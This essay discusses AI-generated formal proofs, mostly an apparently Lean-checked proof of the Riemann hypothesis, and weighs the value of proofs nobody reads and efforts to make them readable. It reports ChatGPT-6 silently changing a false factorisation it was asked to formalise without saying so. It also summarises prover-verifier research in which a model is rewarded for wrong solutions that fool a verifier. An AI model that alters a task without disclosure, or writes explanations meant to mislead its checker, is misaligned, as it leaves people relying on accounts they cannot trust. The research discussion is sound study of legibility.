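Left to Solve is a website that invites people to set their AI agents to work on open problems. According to its home page, "A proof checker, not a person, decides whether it counts." An early version of the page listed 57,410 open problems, 1,939 of them with a Lean statement. Agents had submitted 368 accepted proofs, mostly of known results, and had solved no open problems. The press soon reported much larger numbers. On 1 December, for example, Tom's Guide published *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend*.

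DeMillo disputed these claims the next day in Number 10's *SP-03* (2026), a post on his blog. He wrote that thousands of the accepted entries still needed someone to judge them, and that many already counted as answers to the wrong question. He does not say how many, so their share is unknown. He is also a long-standing critic of formal verification, so he is hardly neutral.

The share is likely to be high, though, because statements that are too weak by accident are the easiest to prove, so agents will probably solve them first. Suppose that only 1% of the 1,939 statements, or about 19, have this flaw. If agents solve all of them and ten real open problems, about two-thirds of their "solutions" will answer the wrong question.

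The site also tells contributors, "The proof is checked by Lean, so no one can take it away." Lean makes the proof hard to dispute, but a contributor can still lose the credit if someone points out that the proved statement was not the open problem.

### Euler's polyhedra

DeMillo and Lipton base their argument about specification on the history of Euler's formula for solids with flat faces. In the mid-eighteenth century, Leonhard Euler found that such a solid satisfies *V* − *E* + *F* = 2, where *V*, *E* and *F* are the numbers of its corners, edges and faces. For a cube this gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Euler took for granted that the solid was convex and in one piece, with no holes or cavities, but mathematicians did not yet have the concepts to say so precisely. A picture frame built from four bars with four faces each gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. A cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle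 gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Mathematicians spent another hundred years on counterexamples and revised definitions before they could say rigorously which solids the formula covers.

DeMillo and Lipton conclude from this that formal definitions need the same scrutiny. The formal statement of an open problem can be a large and delicate piece of software, and an AI model that misreads a boundary condition while writing it may then produce a perfect proof of a trivial or irrelevant problem. They add that mathematicians who wanted to audit the October papers first had to spend days on the definitions.

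They are right about the risk, but their example only partly supports them. Human readers accepted Euler's formula without a condition it needs. If someone had entered his loose notion of a solid into Lean, the formula would have been false and no proof would have compiled. The missing condition would have shown up as a gap in the proof that nobody could fill.

DeMillo and Lipton also predict that formal provers will always report failure on truly interesting theorems, because the definitions never stop changing. By the end of November 2026, Lean had accepted proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem, the classification of finite simple groups and the Riemann hypothesis. Their prediction fails for problems whose definitions mathematicians settled long ago, but it is more plausible for new subjects, where people are still working out what to define. For example, Lean can confirm that Euler's formula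 holds for convex solids, but it can't confirm that convexity is the condition worth studying.

### Vetting a definition once

Defenders of formal proof can reply that statements are far shorter than proofs, and that a community can vet a definition once and then reuse it. The Riemann hypothesis is a good example. Its statement takes a few lines, while the proof takes 17 million, and the same vetted definition of ζ also works for OpenAI's result about zeros above 7/8. Even for finite simple groups, the essential definitions make up only about 2% of the imported code. A few specialists could read those 5,600 lines in weeks.

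The reply is weaker as a description of what people do. Weeks after Axiom's proof became public, nobody was known to have read those 5,600 lines carefully. Reusing a definition also saves no work until someone has written and reviewed it, and about 97% of the problems in Left to Solve's early list had no Lean statement.

Vetting also holds only for a particular version of the code. When Artificial Wasteland moved its files to a newer release of Lean, two files stopped compiling and eight theorems in the others depended on an additional axiom, although the files had not changed. The theorems still meant the same, so this was harmless. A later change to a definition might not be harmless, but software can detect it by comparing the new version with the vetted one.

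AI systems can also take over some of the reading. After Bastounis and colleagues pointed ChatGPT-6 to the suspect Navier–Stokes lemma, it found the extra derivative in under four minutes. For a famous conjecture that dozens of textbooks state in the same way, an AI may be nearly as reliable as an expert at comparing the formal statement with the textbook version, unless it misreads the problem in the same way as the model that translated it. A new question has no textbook version, so the people who asked it have to read the formal statement to find out whether it covers the cases they meant to include.

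## Whether an unread proof is worth anything to people

DeMillo and Lipton grant, for the sake of argument, that the checkers are right and that the formal statement means what people intended. They then ask, "So what?" They doubt that people gain anything from knowing that a proof exists if nobody can learn from it. Many mathematicians and philosophers share at least part of this doubt, for different reasons.

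### Thurston and the table of primes

In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), the geometer William Thurston argued that mathematicians produce human understanding, which counting theorems doesn't measure. He compared people who count theorems to people new to computers who print a table of the first 10,000 primes, then find they have no use for it because they wanted understanding rather than answers. He likewise thought the controversy over the four-colour theorem had little to do with doubts about the proof, and showed that people still wanted one they could understand. But some mathematicians did worry that nobody had checked the whole proof.

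Thurston thinks understanding mathematics takes more than following the steps of a proof. He lists seven ways to think about the derivative of a function, including the slope of a tangent, the speed of a moving object and the best straight-line approximation near a point. Mathematicians switch between these pictures as they work. Thurston warns that the differences between them start to disappear when they are translated into precise formal definitions. A reader who checked every line of a formal proof might therefore still miss most of what its author had in mind.

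*Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people often quote this essay without its context. Thurston was defending himself against Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had criticised mathematicians for announcing results without full proofs and had used his work on three-dimensional spaces as one example. In *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”*, Jaffe and Quinn answered that he had steered the discussion away from honest labelling of what has been proved and from the written record of proof. Thurston had given colleagues plenty of understanding but, according to his critics, too little written proof, whereas an unread formal proof supplies the written proof without the understanding.

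### A proof as a message

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis wrote *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* in 1979 against the movement to prove computer programs correct. They described a social process through which mathematicians come to trust proofs and also make use of them. They called a proof a message to other mathematicians, who take techniques from it and apply them to different problems.

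DeMillo and Lipton now argue that a machine-checked proof nobody can read transmits a single bit, "verified" or "not verified". They say such a proof has effectively zero utility if a graduate student can't learn a new way of thinking from it, and they compare it to a supercomputer's calculation of the trillionth digit of π.

In response to the Riemann announcement, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (2026) that a proof has to be shareable and intelligible to justify belief in a theorem. They acknowledge that mathematicians often take each other's word for results outside their own field. But a proof also offers a reason to believe that doesn't depend on testimony, because in principle anyone with the training can check it for themselves.

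This excludes less than they need it to. Each elementary step of a Lean proof is simple enough to check by hand, so in principle a person could check Alpöge's proof alone too, though it would take several lifetimes. Someone who runs a checker on their own computer doesn't rely on testimony about the theorem either, though they do rely on the machine, as people rely on a calculator. But they still have no idea why the theorem holds. Gamburd quotes Henri Poincaré's remark that understanding a theory takes more than knowing that the route is free of obstacles, and adds that a certificate from a proof checker shows only that the route is not blocked.

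### Definitions before theorems

The mathematician David Bessis thinks that the real value lies in concepts. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), he gives an example from his research in Garside theory, a branch of algebra. He had a feeling that a certain kind of theorem should exist, and looked for definitions that would make it easy to state. Once he had them, he knew at once that the theorem was true and that the proof would be straightforward. One of the definitions later helped him settle a well-known conjecture, which made his reputation. Bessis describes himself as two mathematicians, and calls the one who solved the conjecture a "social parasite" on the better one who wrote the definitions.

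He expects formal mathematics to split into two layers. One is Mathlib, which people will understand. The other is a library he suggests calling "Mathslop", which will hold results that are certainly correct but whose proofs nobody has ever understood.

His example shows that a proof can be the easy part of mathematics. It also shows that answers help people judge definitions, because colleagues could see that the definition was good when it helped to solve an old problem. An unread proof can help a little with this. Someone who proposes a definition wants to know whether it has the consequences they hoped for, and a verified answer settles that even if the proof is messy.

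In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) argue more generally that correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to have epistemic value. They call a proof correct if someone could translate it into a formal system, and say it has epistemic value if it is well suited to the roles proofs play in mathematicians' work.

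Correctness is not necessary for a proof to be valuable, because wrong proofs can be fruitful, as Kempe's failed proof of the four-colour theorem was. Valuable proofs also can't all be required to fit into one chosen formal system. Logicians value Gerhard Gentzen's proof that ordinary arithmetic is free of contradiction, even though it has to use assumptions that go beyond arithmetic. Correctness is not sufficient either, because a proof must also establish something interesting and help mathematicians understand the structures they study.

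The first half of this thesis doesn't count against unread proofs, since correct proofs don't become worthless just because some wrong ones have value. The second half depends heavily on how Weatherall and Wolfson define their terms. If epistemic value means fitness for a practice whose key goal is understanding, a proof that nobody understands lacks it almost by definition. Weatherall and Wolfson also accept that merely knowing whether a theorem is true can be valuable, because it helps to prove other theorems.

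### The Fields medallists' declaration

On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the primary goal of conceptual understanding. In the past, whoever solved a famous problem had almost certainly found new ideas, which colleagues then discussed and simplified until students could learn them from a textbook. AI companies can now announce a solution before anyone has isolated the ideas in it or traced them to earlier work. Within five days the declaration had more than 7,200 signatures.

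Terence Tao, one of the 25, developed the point in his lecture slides *Math 2.0* (2026), which describe a shift from proof scarcity to proof abundance. The number of problems solved was a fairly accurate guide to progress while proofs were scarce, but it no longer is. Grant Sanderson, who runs the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, asks in *If math is more than proof* (2026) what should replace it. He proposes that universities give a new and compelling "motivated explanation" the kind of credit they have given to proofs of open problems.

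These are good reasons to change how people judge mathematicians and AI companies, but weaker reasons to think less of a theorem. A problem is still solved even if its solution no longer shows that somebody has understood something new. Gamburd notes that publishing a theorem used to announce the result, identify who had contributed and show that they understood it, all at the same time. An unread proof still announces the result, and the medallists' complaint is mostly about the other two functions.

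### What people can do with a bare answer

In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician who works on AI at Google DeepMind, replies to the declaration. He agrees that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but calls understanding a kind of luxury. Mathematicians already rely on results they don't fully understand, such as the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof is too long for any one person to absorb. People also live with many natural phenomena they don't understand. He thinks anyone who believes that mathematical truths exist independently of us should welcome machines that find more of them.

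Nguyen compares the change to the history of navigation. Finding a ship's longitude was once a major scientific challenge. Now a satellite receiver does it for people with no expertise, and nobody misses the old methods. But those people rely on engineers who understand how the receiver works, and there may be nobody who understands an unread proof. The classification is a better precedent, although many people together did understand it.

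Timothy Gowers, who also has a Fields Medal, did not sign the declaration. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026), he describes a spectrum of mathematicians, with those who solve problems in order to understand at one end and those who seek understanding because it helps them solve problems at the other. He doesn't want to tell the second group that their temperament is wrong. This is a fair objection to the claim that all mathematicians want the same thing, but it gives unread proofs only modest support, because people who love solving problems usually want to solve them themselves.

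The practical case for bare answers is stronger, partly because they prevent wasted effort. De Toffoli and Duede mention that in May 2026 AI disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years. Anyone still trying to prove it could stop, even if they didn't understand the disproof.

An answer also helps people look for a better proof. They learn whether to try to prove or disprove the statement, and that success is possible, which is not guaranteed because the usual axioms of mathematics leave some statements neither provable nor disprovable. The prime number theorem describes roughly how many primes there are below a given number. Erdős and Atle Selberg found an elementary proof of it half a century after the first proof. DeMillo and Lipton use this case to show that mathematicians honour illuminating second proofs. It also shows that people can keep looking for a better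 explanation after they have an answer.

Sometimes people want only the answer. A company that needs to know whether its encryption software can leak a key may not care why it can't.

### How much one bit is worth

DeMillo and Lipton's figure of one bit is too high for conjectures that experts already believe. In information theory, less surprising messages carry less information. A "yes" carries one bit if the recipient thought yes and no were equally likely. Someone who was already 99% sure of the Riemann hypothesis would get only about a seventieth of a bit from learning that it had been proved.

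But the number of bits in a message is a poor measure of its worth. A jury's verdict of guilty or not guilty is a single bit, and so is the result of many medical tests. Their worth depends on what people will do differently once they know.

In mathematics, much can depend on one verdict because people prove theorems that assume an unproved conjecture. DeMillo and Lipton anticipate this reply. They say that interesting results of this kind remain valid whether or not the conjecture is true, and that nobody systematically goes back to remove the "if". The logic is right, but "if A, then B" gives no reason to believe B until someone establishes A. In 1976, for example, Lowell Schoenfeld showed that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then for every *x* from 2,657 upwards

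|π(*x*) − li(*x*)| < √*x* · ln *x* / (8π)

On the left, π(*x*) is the number of primes up to *x*, and li(*x*) is a standard estimate of it that is easy to calculate. On the right, π is the usual constant. No computer could count the primes below 10¹⁰⁰, but the inequality guarantees that the estimate gets roughly the first 46 of the answer's 98 digits right. This guarantee was conditional until November 2026, when Alpöge's proof removed the condition without anyone having to understand the proof.

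People can also choose which questions to ask, and twenty well-chosen yes-or-no answers are enough to single out one possibility among more than a million. A mathematician with reliable verdicts on proposed lemmas could discard the false ones before spending a month on each. Weatherall and Wolfson recount a 1999 thought experiment by Yehuda Rav, who imagined an oracle that could rule on any mathematical proposition. Rav thought it would doom mathematics, because new concepts and methods come from the search for proofs. He may have been right about where concepts come from, but mathematicians would be unlikely to abandon that search unless the oracle's answers were worth something to them.

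In other cases, knowing only that a theorem has been proved is worth very little. Roger Apéry proved that ζ(3), the sum 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + 1/64 + …, is irrational, meaning that it is not a ratio of two whole numbers. The number theorist Frank Calegari writes in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it* (2026) that this proof has inspired him for over 30 years. He values it for its hints of a hidden link between arithmetic and a special class of functions, rather than for its conclusion. Lean's confirmation that ζ(3) is irrational would, on its own, give him almost none of what he cares about in the proof.

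DeMillo and Lipton's comparison of an unread proof of the Riemann hypothesis to the trillionth digit of π looks more damaging than it is, because they treat two different failures as one. The digit is worth little because hardly anything depends on it, and even a beautiful explanation of why it is that particular digit would not make it much more important. In Weatherall and Wolfson's terms, it isn't interesting. The Riemann hypothesis clearly is, and the only failing of its unread proof is that it doesn't help people understand.

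The critics mostly show that an unread proof lacks one kind of value, the kind most of them care about most. Thurston's essay leaves room for the other kind, which comes from having answers. He recalled that early in his career he thought people wanted a stock of proven theorems they could apply to further questions, and he came to see this as "only one part of the story". How much value a proof has when nobody understands it depends on the problem. Very little may remain if mathematicians cared about the question mainly for the ideas they would have to find to solve it.

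The single bit also describes only the checker's verdict. The file containing the proof holds much more, and parts of it may be readable even if nobody has read them. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge first said a written version would run to over 250,000 pages, then admitted he was joking and gave the length as 60,000. According to Landymore, he had made the proof long on purpose and guessed that most of it was unnecessary. Ideas that someone could later extract from it would also count towards its value.

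### Lost attention and abandoned fields

Even a valuable result can do harm if its release takes up other people's time or drives them out of a subject. DeMillo and Lipton argue that, with AI, producing a mathematical argument now takes no effort, while human attention is as limited as ever. On their account, dealing with OpenAI's 722 manuscripts would require mathematicians to drop their own research and work as unpaid moderators for a company. This complaint applies most to manuscripts without formal proofs, because an expert has to read them to find out whether they are right. If a proof has been formally checked, someone still has to vet its statement, but nobody has to read the proof itself.

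Discouragement among mathematicians is harder to dismiss. Calegari quotes Hugo Duminil-Copin, a Fields medallist who works on percolation, the study of how randomly placed connections link up. Duminil-Copin had expected OpenAI's October release to include a few of his favourite problems, but it contained claimed proofs of every major open problem he had ever mentioned in public.

In reply, Calegari points to the history of finite group theory. In 1972, Daniel Gorenstein announced a plan to classify the finite simple groups. He declared the job done in 1983, but one large case remained incomplete for about two more decades. Calegari considers the classification a huge success but also a failure, because most mathematicians turned to other subjects once the famous problem was solved. Rich questions remained, including why the Monster, the largest of the sporadic groups, exists at all.

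Something similar happened in the 1970s after Thurston, as a young man, quickly proved several dramatic theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a couple of years people were advising students to stay out of the subject, and some told him, as a compliment, that he was killing the field. Thurston blamed his papers, which were too hard for newcomers, and a system that rewards people for being first to prove a theorem, rather than a lack of interesting questions. Bessis discouraged others in a similar way, on a smaller scale. He announced what he considers his best theorem in a remark on the last slide of a talk but never wrote down the proof. He later realised that by claiming the result he had removed anyone else's reason to write it up.

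None of these cases involved AI. Readable proofs would have removed only one of Thurston's two causes, because the credit would still have gone to whoever came first. AI companies can cause both problems on a much larger scale. Landymore reports that another mathematician, who says he had worked on his own proof of the Riemann hypothesis for over a decade, felt he had to release it early after Alpöge's announcement.

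People can learn from a problem that has already been solved. When Gowers was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for cubes, unaware that Euler had done so more than 200 years earlier. He failed, but he noticed a pattern while playing with the numbers. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 differ by 7, 19, 37, 61. Those numbers differ by 12, 18, 24, which in turn differ by 6. In general, taking differences of *n*th powers *n* times gives the constant *n*!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. He understood the topic much better when he met it again in class. A professional whose next job depends on new theorems has less freedom to enjoy spending hours this way.

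Tao (2026) worries that researchers may stop sharing their ideas. In a post on the day of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, he argued that promising problems are now the scarce resource, and that even a rumour that someone is working on one can set off a massive AI effort to solve it first. Gamburd thinks this could bring back the secrecy of the sixteenth century, when Niccolò Tartaglia revealed his method for solving cubic equations to Gerolamo Cardano only after Cardano swore to keep it secret.

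These harms depend on how companies release results and how universities reward them, and people can change both. Levent Doğan, who wrote the second reply in Proofs and Prompts, finds it strange to spend decades rewarding output and then blame machines for being good at producing it. Calegari wants departments to hire people who return to the questions that AI passed over. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a set of recommendations informed by more than 600 survey replies, recommends that companies fund work on understanding their results without directing that work. It also recommends that companies releasing many results at once report how many problems of comparable difficulty their models tried and failed to solve. Tao pointed out in the same post that nobody outside the companies can tell which questions are still hard for AI, and such reports would help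 with this.

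## Turning machine proofs into ones people can read

People began trying to understand Alpöge's proof within hours of its release. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, that only one of the proof's roughly 175,000 files contained any comments to guide them. Making such a proof readable means removing what it doesn't need, finding the lemmas that deserve names, mapping how the parts fit together and writing the argument out in prose.

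### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Volunteers first looked for dead code, lines that the final theorems don't depend on. Jay reports that deleting all of it would have saved at most about 8%, and that the trimmed version never compiled. Dehaye (2026), a mathematician who once worked on the zeta function, writes in *News from the front lines of AI disruption* that the Lean community's wider effort had removed about a fifth of the lines by 26 November.

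By then a much shorter version existed. On 25 November Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, released a rewrite that he and his colleagues had made with Claude, which wrote all the code. It proves the same theorems as the original and comes in two editions. The compact edition has about 113,000 lines, and the readable edition, which has a clearer structure and more documentation, has about 478,000. The original has 17.4 million, so the two editions are about 150 and 36 times shorter. These counts include blank lines and comments. Without them, the compact edition has about 76,000 lines and the readable edition about 300,000.

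Sernau described his method only briefly. He expanded the definitions until he had one long, flat proof, looked for simplifications, and then packed the result into definitions again. To see why this helps, suppose one file converts a distance from miles to kilometres and another converts it back. Each looks reasonable on its own, and deleting either would break the proof. Once someone writes both out in full, the two conversions appear side by side and cancel.

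In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) describes a similar approach to computer programs from his 1980s doctoral thesis. His software looked for recurring patterns in a program and replaced each one with a call to a named routine. He notes that a program may have to be expanded before its patterns become visible. In a proof, the patterns become lemmas. A 30-line argument that occurs 40 times with small variations takes up 1,200 lines, but only about 70 if it is stated once as a general lemma and cited 40 times. The reader also gains a concept, because the lemma's name now stands for something the proof uses repeatedly.

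Sernau said that tidying was not enough for some parts, which needed completely different arguments. He said one of these arguments let him leave out the material on Vandiver's conjecture, an old question in algebraic number theory.

### A map of the argument

Even 76,000 lines are hard to read if you don't know where the argument is going. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online atlas of the original version, divides the argument into 14 components and links them to 107 definitions and theorems in the code. It also includes a short summary of the argument.

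The proof studies the difference between a weighted count of the primes up to *x* and its expected value. The arithmetic part shows that certain combinations of these differences stay below *x*^(½ + 9ε), where ε can be as small as one likes, throughout arbitrarily late stretches, each running from some number *Y* to *Y*^(3/2). The analytic part shows that a zero of ζ with real part β greater than ½ would, roughly speaking, make the difference swing up and down by about *x*^β. For a small enough ε, those swings would break the bound, so no such zero exists. The zeros other than −2, −4, −6 and so on lie symmetrically about the line with real part ½, so any zero to the left of the line would have a partner to the right. Since there are none to the right, all of these zeros lie on the line.

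Nearly all the difficulty is in the upper bound. Its proof uses chains of about √*x* theta lifts, which convert one highly symmetric function into another, along with several other large theories. The atlas separates the bound from the rest of the argument, which Lean has checked on its own with the bound as an explicit assumption. A reader can therefore study the analytic part and take the bound for granted.

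Other maps came from software alone and are much less reliable. The treemap site *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* uses an automatic classifier to assign each file to a field of mathematics, and its labels match a language model's for only about half the files. Tony Zador, who says he is not a mathematician, also generated his map automatically. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, he compares the proof to the brute-force search that Deep Blue used to beat Garry Kasparov at chess, and says the proof apparently needed no new kind of mathematics. A map of this kind can't establish whether he is right, because it shows which fields the lemmas come from but not whether anyone had combined them this way before.

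### Prose accounts and their gaps

Rubinstein posted a 164-page guide, written with Claude, Codex and Gemini, the day after Alpöge's release, and a 265-page version a day later. The guide covers only the zeta function and aims for the style of classical number theory. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from an upper bound for a weighted sum over powers of primes and two other estimates, which it proves from published theorems. It reduces the upper bound to thirteen hypotheses stated in classical terms but proves none of them outright, so the bound remains unproved. The second version also works through the simplest case of the construction in full, as a textbook might.

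Such a guide would not by itself prove anything about the zeros of ζ. But its readers already have good reason to think the theorem is true, because the Lean code has passed every check, so they can learn the overall argument before anyone has written up the rest.

On 2 December, Holtz (2026) followed with *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, a short derivation that builds on Sernau's version and Rubinstein's guide. She samples a weighted sum over certain primes only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on, and shows that these samples are enough to reveal any zero to the right of the line. She acknowledges that, like Rubinstein, she leaves an arithmetic bound underived.

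Both explain why an upper bound of this kind implies the theorem, but neither gives a complete proof of the bound. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson predicted on the day of the release that distilling the proof's ideas would take years. An outline took only days, though he may still be right about the hardest part.

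Writing clearer prose may be the easiest step to automate. In an October post on the social network Mathstodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted a complaint that most of the new AI papers were hard to read, even for experts. Someone had asked Claude for a better-written version of one of them and got it.

### Fluent explanations of the wrong proof

A well-written explanation can still misdescribe the proof. Claude wrote both the code and the documentation in Sernau's readable edition. Lean ignores comments, so its kernel would accept the file even if a comment described a different argument from the one below it. According to Jay, Sernau cautioned that no mathematician had yet read the whole rewrite.

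ChatGPT-6 corrected the false factorisation that Bastounis and colleagues asked it to formalise, without reporting the change. A model that turns code into prose could likewise replace an unusual argument in the code with a familiar one. The reader would then have a correct theorem and a plausible argument for it, but not the argument that Lean checked. If the familiar argument had a gap, the Lean certificate would not reveal it.

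The best defence is to turn as much of the explanation as possible back into formal statements. Someone could state each of Rubinstein's thirteen hypotheses in Lean and derive it from the existing code, and Lean could then check that together they imply the upper bound. The analytic half of the atlas already has this kind of support. Lean can't check a remark such as "the main idea is to combine these two methods", but an expert can test it by trying the idea on a related problem.

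AI can also help find errors in prose. On the day of Alpöge's release, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft, written by hand, in which Alessandro Masullo claimed to prove the same hypothesis. Torres notes that readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. The draft came without a formal proof, so readers had to judge the theorem and the explanation at the same time.

### How much of the length was necessary

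Sernau's rewrite shows that more than 99% of the original lines were unnecessary. But Alpöge made this proof long on purpose, so we shouldn't expect the same of other proofs.

The compact edition is probably not the shortest possible either. Jay quotes a developer called jychang who, when Anthropic's version came out, had covered about 70% of the proof in 35,000 lines, using a single GPT-6.2 agent on a $100 subscription. At that rate, the whole proof would have taken about 50,000 lines. Dehaye, however, found that more than 2,000 further edits in the two days after Sernau's release left the readable edition at about 480,000 lines and cut the number of definitions and theorems behind the main result by only 1.5%. He concluded that the effort was stuck and needed a bigger idea. But two days is a short time, and the editors may have good reasons to leave the readable edition long.

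Line count is also a poor measure of how much new mathematics a proof contains. Letovsky suggests measuring a proof's size relative to a shared library, so that concepts already in the library don't count. According to Jay, the final argument made up only 6.6% of the original. The rest built the tools that argument needed, many of them established theories that Mathlib lacked. As Mathlib grows, the proof will get shorter by Letovsky's measure, even if its ideas stay the same.

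Jay estimates that the compact edition corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, based on Alpöge's joke figure of 250,000 pages for the original. With the corrected figure of 60,000, the same method gives about 310 pages. That estimate is still very rough, because the compact code packs more into each line.

Yu and Jia (2025), in *Truth Without Comprehension*, had feared a different outcome. They argued that even long classical proofs can usually be summarised through their main lemmas, while AI-written proofs often have little structure. Removing any step might stop the proof from compiling, and they thought it plausible that AI was already producing proofs close to the shortest possible.

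The volunteers' experience fits the first part of this, since removing dead code achieved very little. But a proof can be wasteful even when every step in it is needed. Sernau succeeded by replacing much of the original proof, while the volunteers had only been able to remove parts of it.

Yu and Jia are right that some theorems have no short proof. Suppose a rule could calculate, from the length of any statement, a limit on the length of its shortest proof, if it has one. A computer could then decide whether a statement is provable by trying every possible proof up to that limit. Logicians have known since the 1930s that no program can do this for a system as strong as Lean's, so no such rule exists. Some short statements must therefore be provable only by proofs too long for a person to finish reading. The argument doesn't identify these statements, and it gives no reason to think they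 include the theorems mathematicians care about.

A likely candidate is a 2016 computer proof that every red and blue colouring of the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 gives the same colour to some *a*, *b* and *c* with *a*² + *b*² = *c*². Its certificate fills about 200 terabytes, and Yu and Jia note that checking it takes around two days on a computing cluster. People understand how the program divided up the cases, but the only reason the certificate gives for the number 7,825 is that every colouring failed to avoid such a triple.

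### Training for short or clear proofs

Gamburd thinks AI companies will soon produce proofs that nobody could read in a lifetime, because the training reward depends on whether the proof checker accepts a proof, and nothing in the training favours legible ones. Developers can change this incentive, and two research teams have tried.

In *ProofOptimizer*, Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to shorten Lean proofs. The model proposes shorter versions of a proof, Lean checks them, and the model trains on those that pass, so people don't have to supply examples. Once trained, the model repeatedly shortens its own output. It shortened proofs written by other AI systems by 87% on miniF2F, a set of school and olympiad problems, and by 57% on PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems. It shortened one system's proofs from the 2025 International Mathematical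 Olympiad by 49%.

These are large reductions, but a shorter proof isn't always clearer. Lean has commands that search for a proof automatically, and replacing twenty lines of reasoning with one such command shortens the file but gives the reader less explanation. Sernau's team evidently saw a difference, since their readable edition has four times as much code as the compact one. Shortening can also hide something an expert wants to know. Dehaye points out that the condensed Riemann proof relies on a positive number that it never computes. The theorem depends only on the number being positive, but Dehaye thinks the account is incomplete without its value.

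Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) aimed directly at clarity in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, using prose solutions to school arithmetic problems. When they rewarded a model only for correct answers, its solutions became harder to follow, and people with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes in judging them. The team then trained a small model, the verifier, to tell right solutions from wrong ones, and a larger model, the prover, to play two roles. In the helpful role, the prover was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. In the other, it was rewarded for wrong solutions that fooled the verifier. Over many rounds the verifier became harder to fool, and people became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions.

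The helpful prover wrote clearer solutions but gained only about half as much accuracy as a model trained for correct answers alone, perhaps partly because one model had to solve each problem and explain it in the same text. Alpöge and Claude first found a proof, and others made it shorter and clearer afterwards, so making it readable did not require giving up a correct result. The experiment also measured only whether people could tell a right solution from a wrong one. Lean already checks whether a formal proof is correct, and a reader of the Riemann proof wants to know why the theorem holds.

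### How far explanation can go

Borretti (2026), in *Mathematics Without Mathematicians*, expects AI to leave human mathematicians behind but also to become a better teacher than people, which suggests that it could explain almost anything a person is able to absorb. But he thinks AI will push so far beyond elementary mathematics that nobody could reach the frontier in a lifetime, however narrowly they specialised.

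Someone who reads ten pages of mathematics every day for 40 years reads about 146,000 pages. At that rate, the 60,000-page version of Alpöge's proof would take 16 years, while 310 pages would take a month. But the page count leaves out what a reader must already know. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's remark that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. If each new theorem depends on many earlier ones that only AI systems know, the prerequisites could become impossible to learn even if every proof is short.

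Borretti's prediction depends on the frontier advancing faster than explanations improve. In the past, better explanations have greatly shortened the route to the frontier. Calculus was once at the frontier, and schools now teach it to teenagers without having them read Newton first. Good general lemmas have the same effect on a smaller scale. Nobody knows whether explanations can improve fast enough to keep up with AI systems that run continuously, and a human lifetime is a hard limit, unlike earlier obstacles. A group of specialists could go further than one person by dividing up the subject, as specialists did to classify the finite simple groups, but each of them would have to trust the others.

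He also predicts that explanations of frontier mathematics will have no human audience, but they still have one now. When the number theorist Jack Thorne spoke about the Riemann proof in Cambridge, the audience barely fit in the lecture theatre, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

Chess is a mixed precedent. Carter notes in *The Legibility Problem* that grandmasters are stronger than ever because they study the moves of computer programs, although no one fully understands some of those moves. He wants research groups to build AI systems specifically to explain discoveries, rather than hope that the systems making the discoveries will also explain them. Sernau's rewrite is an early example of this division of labour, with Claude used for both the discovery and the explanation.

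Yu and Jia would go further and require every proof to have a version suited to each reader. That version must fit the reader's time and effort, and its meaning may differ from the original's only by an amount the reader accepts. They admit that no standard measure of that difference exists, and that some proofs may have no such version. Their proposed software would replace omitted parts with digital fingerprints, which can show that those parts haven't changed but don't explain them.

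Whether such proofs will be common depends partly on how much machines rely on theories that people have developed. The number theorist Peter Sarnak has proposed a way to find out, which Gamburd describes. Give an AI system no outside data or theory, state a conjecture of Srinivasa Ramanujan's in its original form, and ask whether it is true. The conjecture starts from the infinite product

*q* · (1 − *q*)²⁴ · (1 − *q*²)²⁴ · (1 − *q*³)²⁴ · …

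Multiplying this out gives a sum of powers of *q*. For a prime *p*, the number in front of *q*^*p* should lie between −2*p*^(11/2) and 2*p*^(11/2). For *p* = 2 it is −24, well within the limit of about 90. Stating this takes only school algebra, but Pierre Deligne's proof in the 1970s relied on decades of work in algebraic geometry.

Sarnak expects the system to fail this test and most theorems whose known proofs depend on such theories. If he is right, machines will have to use concepts that organise a subject, and people need those same concepts to understand and communicate a proof. Otherwise, mathematicians may learn that important statements are true without any idea why.

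Alpöge's proof doesn't decide the matter, because Claude had learned from the human literature and the proof draws heavily on it. This also helps explain why readable accounts appeared so quickly. Rubinstein could cite published theorems for many of the steps, and his readers could look them up. A proof from a system that had invented its own theories would have no such literature, and someone would first have to work out what its definitions were for.

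## What other AI systems gain from a formal proof

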